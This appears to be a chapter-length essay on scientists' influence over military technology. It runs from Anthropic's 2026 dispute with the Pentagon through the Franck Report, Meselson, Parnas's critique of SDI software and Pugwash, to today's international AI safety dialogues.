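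Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered the company's products removed within 180 days.

The government had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a proper chance to respond. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The court accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but did not accept that it could punish Anthropic.

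On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law, a 2018 act on the security of government purchasing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in military systems was a security risk. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, the two judges who later formed the majority had stressed that AI models are unpredictable. Anthropic had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. But every supplier's models are unpredictable, so this does not explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic's.

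Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending then, so the ruling against Anthropic stood. Meanwhile, the California court noted that the government was discussing sensitive uses of Mythos with Anthropic, although it had called the company a risk.

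Thayer (2026) makes the case for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that commanders can't plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of an essential system. Voters can also remove a government, but they have no say over a company's terms of use. This argument justifies buying from another supplier, but not barring contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated business. CCIA, an industry group, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk, which may deter other companies from asking for limits.

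Google's contract contains weaker versions of the same two limits: its AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Google must also adjust its safety filters if the government asks. Even a binding clause would do little to reassure a rival state, which cannot read a classified contract or check whether anyone follows it.

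### Will someone else do it?

Hegseth's remark about other vendors is the usual objection to refusing, that someone else will do the work and so refusal changes nothing. The strength of this objection depends on how likely a replacement is and how long it takes to find one.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a project would do 100 units of harm a year for ten years, or 1,000 in all. If a researcher refuses, a replacement appears with probability *r* after a delay. Refusal averts all the harm if nobody appears, and only the harm of the delay if somebody does. The expected harm averted is therefore

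(1 − *r*) × total harm + *r* × harm during the delay.

If *r* is 0.9 and the delay is half a year, refusing averts 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 50 = 145 units of harm, about a seventh of the total. This assumes that the project still ends on its original date. If it ends half a year late instead, the delay averts nothing and refusing averts only 100 units.

For Wiener's paper, *r* was close to 1 and the delay was perhaps only the time needed to write to a government office. Anthropic's refusal had little more effect. By 1 May, nine weeks after Hegseth's deadline, eight companies had agreements for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). If *r* is 1 and the delay is nine weeks, refusal averts about 17 units out of 1,000. The true effect may have been larger if the replacements were less capable than Claude,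 which Hegseth had praised for its "exquisite capabilities".

If others refuse too and *r* falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the harm averted rises from 145 to 525. Few companies can supply a frontier model, so if all of them had insisted on Anthropic's two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept the limits, use weaker models or try to compel the companies by law. But each company had a commercial reason to sign before the others, much like Joliot's reason to publish.

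This calculation leaves out the following effects:

- A public refusal may persuade others, or bring a question into court or an election. Later refusals may then lower *r*. The resignation of the computer scientist David Parnas from a missile-defence panel in 1985 had most of its effect through the argument Parnas published.
- Someone who leaves can no longer influence the work from inside. The replacement may be less careful, in which case refusal could even increase the harm. Turner's failure to stop Google's contract shows that influence from inside can also be small.
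- The work may do good. If the same project also brought benefits of 120 units a year, refusing would forfeit about 174 units of benefit to avert 145 of harm.

Being replaceable reduces a researcher's effect on a project's benefits and harms by the same proportion, so it cannot settle whether the project is worth doing. It also weakens the case for taking the job, since a researcher who joins to defend the country may be just as replaceable as one who refuses. Some people would refuse even if they were certain someone else would step in, because they object to doing the work themselves. Wiener partly held this view, and calculating the consequences of refusal does not rebut it.

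### When defence work is justified

Rotblat had a good reason to join the bomb project, since a British or American bomb might have deterred Germany from using one if it had been close to building its own. He was not an absolute pacifist and admitted, 40 years later, that he might do the same again in a similar situation. States still face threats, and armed forces need computer scientists to secure their communications, find flaws in their software and test weapons before soldiers depend on them. Some military work also makes war less likely. An early-warning system that gives fewer false alarms reduces the risk of a mistaken launch, and much of the research on checking compliance with treaties takes place in government weapons laboratories.

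It is also hard to tell in advance which military work will be destabilising. Wiener could not imagine guided missiles doing anything but harm. Yet missiles on submarines, which are hard to find, later allowed nuclear states to retaliate after an attack, giving their rivals a reason not to strike first. Missiles also cut the warning time of an attack from hours to minutes, which made crises more dangerous. A researcher asked to work on missiles in 1947 would have had trouble predicting whether they would be stabilising on balance.

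A company can refuse particular uses of its technology, as Anthropic did, without rejecting all defence work because of its worst applications. Individuals can set a similar condition by deciding before they start which change of purpose would make them leave. Rotblat's reason for building the bomb disappeared in late 1944, but most of the colleagues who had shared it were by then too absorbed in the work to stop.

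## Advising governments and disputing their technical claims

Some scientists who stayed on the atomic bomb project tried to influence what the government would do with the bomb. A researcher can try to influence a government privately, by advising the officials who decide, or publicly, by showing that a technical claim behind a policy is wrong.

A confidential adviser has to reach someone with power over a decision before that person makes it, and often needs a security clearance to learn what the options are. In exchange for access, the adviser accepts secrecy, which lets officials ignore the advice without explaining why. A public critic doesn't need access, but does need to make a claim that other experts can check. Legislators have no particular reason to defer to a programmer who calls a weapon immoral, but they have more reason to listen to one who explains why it will not work, especially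 if other programmers can follow the reasoning and agree.

### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

In June 1945, a month after Germany surrendered, seven scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory wrote a secret report for the secretary of war. The physicist James Franck led the group, which included Szilard. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years, because scientists elsewhere already knew the basic physics. It also argued that the country could not monopolise the world's uranium, and that building more bombs than a rival would not make the country safe, because a rival that feared being outgunned might be tempted to strike first.

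The scientists advised against an early, unannounced attack on Japan, whether or not states could agree to control nuclear weapons. If states could agree, a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an agreement, so the United States should first demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. If states could not agree, even a demonstration might be a mistake, because the arms race would begin "not later than the morning after". It would then be better to keep other countries guessing for as long as possible.

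The Franck Report acknowledged that using the bomb might save American lives, but it could only assert that the long-term costs might be greater. The scientists also could not know how much Soviet spies had already reported, and that spying made delay less valuable than it seemed.

The government's Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb's use, had its own Scientific Panel of Fermi, Lawrence, Arthur Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer. According to *The Franck Report and Its Critics*, the panel concluded that no technical test would convince Japan to surrender. On 21 June the committee recommended using the bomb as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by other buildings. Officials did not have to overrule the scientists, because more senior scientists agreed with them. But neither the panel's prediction about Japanese leaders nor Franck's about Soviet leaders was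 a matter of physics.

Szilard then organised a petition to President Truman, which 70 scientists signed in July. It asked him not to use the bomb unless he had published the surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Szilard sent it through official channels. The army did not deliver it to the secretary of war's office until 1 August, and Truman apparently never saw it.

Franck and colleagues correctly predicted a nuclear arms race. They expected other countries to overcome the American head start in three or four years, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Their other forecasts were less accurate. They thought a rival might catch up within ten years, but the Soviet stockpile did not match the American one until the late 1970s. They also thought a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT was ten years away, but the bomb dropped on Nagasaki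 two months later was about that powerful. The surprise attack they feared has not happened.

After the war, scientists could make their case openly. In November 1945 some of them founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists. It opposed a bill that would have given the armed forces most of the control over atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress created a civilian commission instead. This time the scientists were early enough to influence the law, and legislators needed them to explain the subject. But the law that created the commission also imposed strict secrecy on nuclear research, and the federation did not get the international control of atomic energy it wanted.

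### Meselson and biological weapons

Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who did not attend the Asilomar meeting, had more success with private advice. While working for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the summer of 1963, he learned that officers valued biological weapons partly because they were much cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson thought their low cost was a reason to get rid of them. The United States already had nuclear weapons, so it had little to gain from a cheap alternative and much to lose if poorer countries copied it.

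In 1967 Meselson helped deliver a petition from about 5,000 scientists asking the White House to review its policy. Two years later Henry Kissinger, whom he knew from Harvard, became President Nixon's national security adviser and asked for Meselson's views. On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, keeping only defensive research. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

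Nixon had other reasons to agree. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had asked for a review, and many officers doubted the value of biological weapons, which act slowly and depend on the weather. Nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. Thousands of sheep had died in 1968 near an army site in Utah that was testing nerve gas, and critics at home and abroad were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Britain had also proposed a treaty limited to biological weapons. Renouncing these weapons would bring Nixon credit while giving up little of military value.

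The secret Soviet programme continued despite the convention. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which Meselson at first found plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led an investigation that traced the victims to a narrow zone downwind of the site. His advice in 1969 had rested on what the United States would lose if such weapons spread, so it did not depend on Soviet honesty. But an expert on a weapon may know little about whether a rival is secretly making it.

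### Parnas and the "Star Wars" software

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to find a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars", explored weapons in space and on the ground that would shoot missiles down. Computers would have to detect an attack, calculate where the missiles were going, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check which shots had hit.

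The SDI office appointed nine scientists, at $1,000 a day, to advise on this. One of them, the software engineer David Parnas, resigned on 28 June 1985 (Mohr, 1985, *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*). He was the first scientist working for the office known to have quit, according to the Los Angeles Times (*Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*). Unlike Wiener, he did not object to weapons work in general, and he remained a consultant to the navy.

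*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) contains the eight essays Parnas had sent with his resignation. They begin by contrasting software with most other engineering. A slightly heavier load bends a beam slightly more, so an engineer who has tested a few loads can predict the ones in between, but a program that works for one input may fail completely for the next. Testing every case is rarely possible. For example, a program with 50 independent yes-or-no conditions has about 1.1 quadrillion combinations, which would take about 36 years to check at a million tests a second.

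Good software is possible despite this, because programmers test it in realistic conditions, watch it fail and repair it. Parnas argued that nobody could do this for a missile defence:

1. The programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, and the enemy could change these on the day of the attack.
2. Nobody could test the whole system realistically before a nuclear war. Even minor changes to the software in military aircraft need flight tests, and faults still appear in battle.
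3. Nobody could repair the programs during an attack that might last 30 minutes. In other operations the armed forces relied on such repairs, and the navy had flown programmers to its ships by helicopter.

Parnas concluded that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software, though he did not claim that it would certainly fail. A government without good reason to trust it could not safely give up its own missiles, so nuclear weapons would not become obsolete.

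He also rejected the usual technical remedies. The AI programs of the time followed rules that programmers had added one by one as failures appeared, so nobody could predict when the programs would fail next. Mathematical proofs of correctness worked only for small programs, and the proofs he had seen covered fewer than 500 lines. A proof also shows only that a program meets its specification, and nobody could write a reliable specification for an unknown attack.

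Commander James Offutt of the SDI office told Mohr it was "probably true" that current programming techniques would not be reliable enough, but said the panel's job was to find better ones. He thought computer simulations could provide realistic tests. But the people who write a simulation have to guess what the enemy will do, and if they make the same wrong guess as the programmers, the simulation will not reveal the mistake.

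### The Eastport group's reply

The remaining panel members answered in December 1985 in the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985*. They accepted much of what Parnas had said, agreeing that software of that size would contain errors and that neither AI nor proofs would be sufficient. They also criticised contractors for designing the sensors and weapons first and treating software as something to add later.

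They nevertheless concluded that the software was feasible with technology that could be ready within several years, if designers made the parts of the system less dependent on each other. Satellites would fight in small groups and share information only when it was available. The panel estimated that closer coordination in some tasks would improve performance by only about 20 per cent. Engineers could then test a few groups and infer how the whole system would perform. The panel compared this with testing offensive missiles. If 16 of 20 test missiles hit their targets, planners can expect about 80 per cent to do so in a war, since one missile's failure does not usually cause another's.

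A hypothetical example shows how much depends on this independence. Suppose 5,000 warheads have to pass three layers of defence, each of which stops 80 per cent of those that reach it. If the layers fail independently, 5,000 × 0.2³, or 40 warheads, get through. Now add a 10 per cent chance that a shared software error, or an unexpected kind of decoy, defeats all three layers at once. The expected number rises to 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 5,000, or 536. Small tests could measure each layer's 80 per cent success rate accurately without revealing the 10 per cent chance of a shared failure. In his essays, Parnas had listed independent failures among the conditions under which fault-tolerant software had worked, and argued that a missile defence would not meet those conditions.

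The two sides also had different standards. The Eastport group expected early versions to be good enough to make Soviet planners doubt that an attack would succeed, but not nearly perfect. In notes preserved as SAILDART's *Computing for SDI* (1985), John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, had written that "there is no law of computer science" against verifying even the most complex programs. This is a fair objection to the word "impossible", but it does not resolve the lack of a specification.

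### How much the criticism achieved

Parnas had allies in Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which began in 1981 with a mailing list about nuclear war at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, according to *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020). Its members debated whether to argue that military computing was wrong or that it would not work, and mostly chose the second. They circulated Parnas's essays, even though he did not share all their objections. Finn and DuPont think CPSR was credible because its members questioned their own technology, sometimes at the risk of losing jobs or contracts. Membership peaked at 3,100 in 1988–89 and fell as the Cold War ended.

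CPSR also sponsored a debate at MIT in 1985, in which Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum argued against two Eastport members, Charles Seitz and Danny Cohen. Bowyer (2002), in *“Star Wars” Revisited*, summarises Parnas's position as "We can't test it" and Seitz's reply as "We can build it", and judges that Seitz did not refute Parnas. Bowyer separates this technical dispute from the political question of whether to build the system. Some of Reagan's supporters say the effort of responding to SDI helped bring down the Soviet Union, which could be true even if the defence would not have worked.

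The historian Rebecca Slayton, author of *Arguments That Count*, has studied why some technical arguments influence policy and others do not. In *The problem of missile defence*, a review of her book, Webber (2014) writes that the arguments about software began to register with the Reagan administration only after Parnas resigned in 1985. Officials already knew about the problem. Cimbala (2014), in *Review Essay (No. 21)*, quotes Slayton's finding that software was the main computing challenge from the Defense Department's first studies of SDI. The problem had also been made public, as Jacky recalls in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, in an article Jacky wrote for *The Atlantic* that June. Parnas added the authority of someone the government had chosen. In Science Codex's *Who Speaks For Science?*, Slayton notes that computer scientists had only gradually gained enough status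 to sit on such panels, and that his resignation put the issue on the front page of *The New York Times*.

Computing professionals remained divided over SDI. *Speaking as scientists* compares them with physicists, who reached some agreement by appealing to natural laws. Computing professionals had no comparable laws, and their arguments stayed split between theory and practice. Congress's technical advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment later sided largely with Parnas. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* reported that, after almost two years of study, the office thought the system would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time it was used.

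The critics did not stop the spending, which Finn and DuPont put at $22 billion over eight years. The government never built the system, but the expense and the end of the Cold War may be enough to explain that without Parnas's criticism. The argument over the software still mattered for arms control. According to Cimbala, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev nearly agreed to abolish nuclear weapons at Reykjavik in 1986, but failed because they disagreed over SDI. If Reagan had accepted that nobody could trust the software, he would have had less reason to protect the programme.

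### Does the argument apply to military AI?

How far Parnas's argument applies to a military system depends on how often people use the system and how much they can learn from its failures. Armed forces can test a drone in combat every day and change its software overnight. *The DoDs Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* describes how the US Navy updated the combat software on its Aegis warships at sea in 2024. For such weapons, the time needed for repairs is no longer the main obstacle, although each update also needs testing and may introduce new faults.

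The argument still largely applies to systems meant for rare, enormous events, such as a nuclear attack. President Trump's Golden Dome, a planned missile defence for the whole United States, is the closest successor to SDI. Its first tests were designed to validate software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*. Such tests can find many faults but cannot reproduce an unknown attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses* adds that modern defences face a wider range of threats, from more regions, and must combine data from systems that other countries control.

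Engineers train a machine-learning model on examples instead of writing out its rules, so it may handle variations that no programmer listed. But an enemy can choose situations unlike the training examples, and researchers have fooled image-recognition models with changes too small for a person to notice. Parnas's complaint that nobody could predict when an AI program would fail therefore still applies. His limit of 500 lines for proofs no longer holds, because computers now check proofs about far larger programs. The lack of a specification remains a problem, since nobody can state precisely what every possible decoy looks like.

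When AI only recommends an action, a person can catch its mistakes, but this safeguard is weaker if the person has no time to check. The Space Review describes an American military system that tracks targets and recommends weapons, and that has cut the time between detection and firing from hours to minutes.

### Advice and criticism in 2025–26

An expert quoted in Scientific American's *What's the Plan for 'Golden Dome'?* objected that Hegseth had gutted the office that would have overseen Golden Dome's tests, and that the programme was exempt from the usual rules on testing weapons before buying them. Senator Mark Kelly asked Hegseth whether he had cut the office because of its plans for Golden Dome. Hegseth denied this and blamed years of unnecessary delays, Defense Daily reported. Kelly urged him to restore the staff and convene a group of scientists.

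Kelly mentioned an ideal reliability of 99.99 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident of that from tests alone, engineers would need nearly 30,000 independent, realistic trials without a failure. No missile defence programme could run that many, so any claim of such reliability would have to rest on simulations or on tests of separate parts, as the Eastport group proposed.

In *The Golden Dome Proposal*, the physicist Frederick Lamb (2026) lists eight American missile defence programmes since the 1950s and notes that most were never fully deployed and none was shown to be effective in real battle. Legislators can check this record more easily than an argument about software, but supporters can answer that technology has improved.

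Advisers on AI have tended to avoid military questions or policy recommendations. The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned and more than 100 experts contributed to, summarises evidence without proposing policies. The UN's new 40-member scientific panel on AI can consider only non-military uses. These limits probably made the report and the panel easier for governments to accept, but they leave the most destabilising uses to classified advice or outside critics.

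Companies now give some of that classified advice. An adviser with a contract at stake has good access to officials but is easier for them to dismiss. OpenAI and Anthropic privately told the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses they found in 2026, and the NSA used the findings to support a migration it already wanted. When Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, officials saw this as a supplier trying to limit its customer.

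### Timing, access and what officials already wanted

| | Franck Report, 1945 | Meselson, 1969 | Parnas, 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Eight weeks before Hiroshima | During a policy review | Years before any decision to deploy |
| Access | Through the bomb project's own officials | Personal contact with the national security adviser | A seat on the panel, which he gave up |
| What officials wanted | To end the war quickly | To drop weapons of doubtful value | To continue the research |
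| Result | Rejected | Adopted | Research continued, but doubts spread |

Franck's group also got its report to Washington before the committee met, so access does not explain the different results. The group's advice conflicted with the immediate aim of officials who had spent years and about $2 billion preparing the bomb. Meselson gave Nixon's officials reasons for something many of them already favoured. Parnas had more time than Franck, and his public criticism could reach Congress, which voted on the SDI budget every year. Congress had already cut $400 million from the SDI office's request the year before he resigned, so his criticism added to existing doubts.

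Successful advice may therefore have changed less than it appears. If Nixon would have renounced biological weapons anyway, Meselson's main influence may have been on a narrower question. Officials disagreed about whether the decision covered toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce, and Meselson argued that it should. Nixon included them in February 1970. Outside experts probably have the best chance of influencing details like this, which officials have to settle but do not yet feel strongly about. The NSA's reported rules for AI research on cryptography were still at that stage in December 2026.

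## Unofficial talks between scientists of rival states

An adviser can usually persuade only one government, but an agreed limit on weapons needs the rival's consent too. Scientists can sometimes reach a rival government by meeting unofficially with colleagues who advise it. Specialists call these meetings Track II diplomacy and official negotiations Track I. If officials take part without speaking for their governments, the meeting is Track 1.5.

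### How an idea gets from one government to another

Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, gives two reasons why such talks might make war less likely. Participants can explore proposals that a negotiator with instructions could not mention. They also learn about the other side's intentions, which may make both governments more confident that an agreement would hold. Several things have to go right first:

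1. Organisers invite people who can't negotiate for their governments but can get a hearing from officials at home. Someone too close to the government will only repeat its position, and someone too far from it will have nobody to report to.
2. Participants meet in private and promise not to reveal who said what, so that they can try out ideas their governments reject. A leak could cost one of them a job, or worse.
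3. They settle on technical terms. DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments, points out that "control" of AI in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cyber security or a preference for domestic technology. Two experts could therefore sign the same sentence and mean different things.
4. Somebody changes their mind, or goes home with a new proposal. Politeness is easy to mistake for agreement.
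5. That person convinces officials, who may distrust an argument that came from the rival.
6. The officials are able to act on it, because a decision is pending and other interests do not block it.

If the last four steps each had an even chance of success, only one meeting in 16 would affect policy, but a series of 20 would have about a 72 per cent chance of doing so at least once. This calculation assumes that the meetings are independent, whereas a hostile government can make all 20 fail. Still, it illustrates why Rani judges Track II by its greatest successes rather than by a typical meeting.

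### Pugwash

On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented a manifesto in London that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. It asked scientists of all political views to meet and assess the danger from nuclear weapons. Rotblat was among the 11 signatories, as was Frédéric Joliot, who had refused to join Szilard's secrecy pact in 1939.

Russell and Rotblat planned a conference in India, but the Suez crisis prevented it. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton then paid for a meeting in July 1957 at his birthplace, the Canadian village of Pugwash. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries came, including three from the Soviet Union and one from China. Szilard and Weisskopf, who had proposed that pact, also attended. Everyone took part as an individual, and the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs have kept that rule.

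Participants have made large claims about the conferences' influence. In a draft report of September 1972, Mikhail Millionshchikov, a leading Soviet member, credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, including the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests and the Biological Weapons Convention. He had reason to overstate that contribution, since he was describing his own movement to the leadership of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for their efforts against nuclear arms, but the award does not show how much those efforts achieved.

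### The argument against missile defence

The most closely studied claim is that Pugwash helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defences against missiles. Soviet leaders had needed persuading. When American officials proposed such limits in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, objected that defensive weapons saved lives and that the two sides should limit offensive ones instead.

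American scientists answered that defences would be futile, because the other side could defeat them with decoys or extra warheads, and also dangerous. A defence is most useful to the side that starts the war. Suppose two states each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles, and one builds 100 perfect interceptors. If its rival fires all its missiles, 900 warheads get through. But if the state with the interceptors strikes first and destroys 900 missiles on the ground, it can stop all 100 fired in reply.

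Physics Today's *Arms control physics* traces the discussions to 1964 and credits the physicist Lev Artsimovich and another senior Soviet scientist with helping to change the view that led to the treaty. *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*, also in Physics Today, reports that a group of Soviet scientists wrote to the Federation of American Scientists in 1983, recalling that American physicists had convinced senior Soviet colleagues in the late 1960s. But the group was writing more than a decade later and wanted the Americans' help.

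*Unarmed Forces*, by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, makes the fullest case for the scientists' influence, following their work with Soviet governments from Khrushchev to Gorbachev. Rani tested this account claim by claim and found fairly good evidence that the talks changed Soviet scientists' minds, but weaker evidence that those scientists then persuaded their government. Rani thought it equally likely that Soviet leaders would have limited missile defences even if nobody had convinced them that the technology was destabilising. Defences were expensive, and the United States was about to build its own.

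Soviet scientists might have reached the same view without Pugwash. Andrei Sakharov, whose secret weapons work kept him away from foreign conferences, urged the leadership in July 1967 to accept the American proposal, though colleagues may have passed the argument on to him. By then, Soviet leaders were also hearing the argument from American officials.

One reader of Rani's study, who was writing a doctorate on arms control agreements, pointed out that the treaty also needed formal negotiations and a private channel between Henry Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. The reader also worried that Rani had chosen the case because it was a success. Rani replied that the aim was to find out how much such talks can achieve at best. Rani also concluded that the treaty was something of a side issue in slowing the arms race, so even this best case had a modest result.

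Historians may never establish who persuaded whom at the Pugwash conferences, because the confidentiality that lets participants speak freely also leaves few records. *Pugwash literature review* (Rubinson, 2019) lists the privacy of the meetings among the obstacles to research. Kubbig (1998), using sources that nobody had examined systematically, found that the conferences were historically important as a place to communicate but had clear limits.

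### Von Hippel, Velikhov and Gorbachev

After President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov set up a committee of Soviet scientists. In 1983 its members wrote to ask whether American scientists had changed their minds about missile defence. Frank von Hippel, a physicist who chaired the Federation of American Scientists, and its director, Jeremy Stone, replied that they wanted the ABM Treaty strengthened. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran recall in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (2026) that the two groups began visiting each other.

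In December 1984 Velikhov accompanied Mikhail Gorbachev, then a young member of the Soviet leadership, on a trip to Britain. He became a close adviser to Gorbachev, who took over the Soviet Union in March 1985. Velikhov's contacts with Americans led to joint seismic monitoring near nuclear test sites and to an American delegation's visit to a Soviet laser centre in Kazakhstan. A Pentagon publication had described the centre as part of a secret Soviet equivalent of "Star Wars", but the visitors found only low-powered lasers.

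According to a 1996 newsletter of the American Physical Society, the committee persuaded Gorbachev in 1986 not to copy Reagan's programme, because countermeasures would be much cheaper. His decision meant that the programme's American supporters could not point to a Soviet competitor. The committee's American contacts may have strengthened its case, but Velikhov had already taken part in Soviet reviews that exposed the weaknesses of space-based defence.

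At a workshop in Washington in October 1991, Thomas Neff, a physicist at MIT, suggested to Viktor Mikhailov, the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy, that the Soviet Union dilute the uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. Mikhailov liked the idea and soon became Russia's minister of atomic energy. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium from about 20,000 warheads. The resulting fuel met roughly half the needs of American reactors and earned Russia about $17 billion. Neff had put the idea directly to someone who could act on it, and both countries gained from the sale.

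Von Hippel and colleagues took part in most of these events, so their account is not neutral. They credit Gorbachev with ending the Cold War and say that they and many others "helped facilitate" the cuts in nuclear weapons that followed.

### Were the Soviet delegates free to speak?

Velikhov was a vice-president of a state academy, and his freedom had limits. In 1985 he said "we do not need anyone's permission" for the monitoring project. But when Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, offered an agreement in May 1986, Velikhov sought government approval over a weekend before signing it. Rotblat admitted in 1998 that a few Soviet participants in Pugwash "were obviously sent to push the party line", but said that most were genuine scientists.

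Some Americans suspected the Soviet Union of manipulating the Pugwash conferences, and in 1980 a congressional intelligence committee received a report that Soviet delegates were using them for propaganda. *Perpetuating Pugwash Brainwash*, published by the American conservative group Eagle Forum, complains that Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow attended a 1960 meeting in Moscow and joined the Kennedy administration weeks later. Wiesner had also advised the Soviets to protect their missile sites against attack. To an arms control specialist this was sensible advice, because a state whose missiles can survive an attack has less reason to fire them early. Unofficial talks are useful because of the same access to future officials that alarmed Eagle Forum.

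The lack of freedom on one side matters most if the talks are meant to change public opinion, since Soviet scientists could not campaign against their own government. It matters less if the aim is to get an argument to officials. A scientist trusted by the Soviet leadership was a better messenger than a dissident, provided that the scientist accurately passed on what the Americans had said.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

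The closest AI counterpart to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), organised by the non-profit Safe AI Forum. The founders of IDAIS are Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has signed several of its statements.

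At the first meeting, near Oxford in October 2023, participants asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. In Beijing the following March, they proposed "red lines" for AI. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* says that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, act to gain undue power, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. It also sets red lines on cyberattacks and deception.

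IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued in Venice in September 2024, called for emergency preparedness and research on independent verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, the group asked governments and researchers to keep AI under human control.

The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, was the most relevant to cyber conflict. Signatories warned that non-state attackers with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level abilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). They asked states to protect critical infrastructure and strengthen safeguards on frontier models. Rival governments can agree fairly easily that criminals should not have such tools, but would find it harder to agree on how they use AI against each other.

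Other exchanges are more technical. American and Chinese researchers attended, as individuals, a May 2026 meeting in Singapore that led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which includes work on measuring the risk of losing control of AI and on secure facilities for testing models. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and security since 2019 and worked on a shared glossary.

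On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who expressed enthusiasm, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Hinton also held private meetings with Chinese officials in Shanghai.

Any effect on policy is much harder to trace. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a July 2026 speech in which President Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control". DigiChina's commentators thought this explicit reference was new, and it matches the dialogues' main concern. But Xi could have heard the same warning within China. Zheng Nanning, a Chinese AI expert who had briefed the Politburo in April 2025, warned publicly that July about losing control of AI that improves itself.

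### Official contacts in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials think such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing can expect to learn about the United States in the same way, so both sides have reason to attend but disclose little.

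On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Their delegations discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security, despite American accusations that China was stealing AI technology (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

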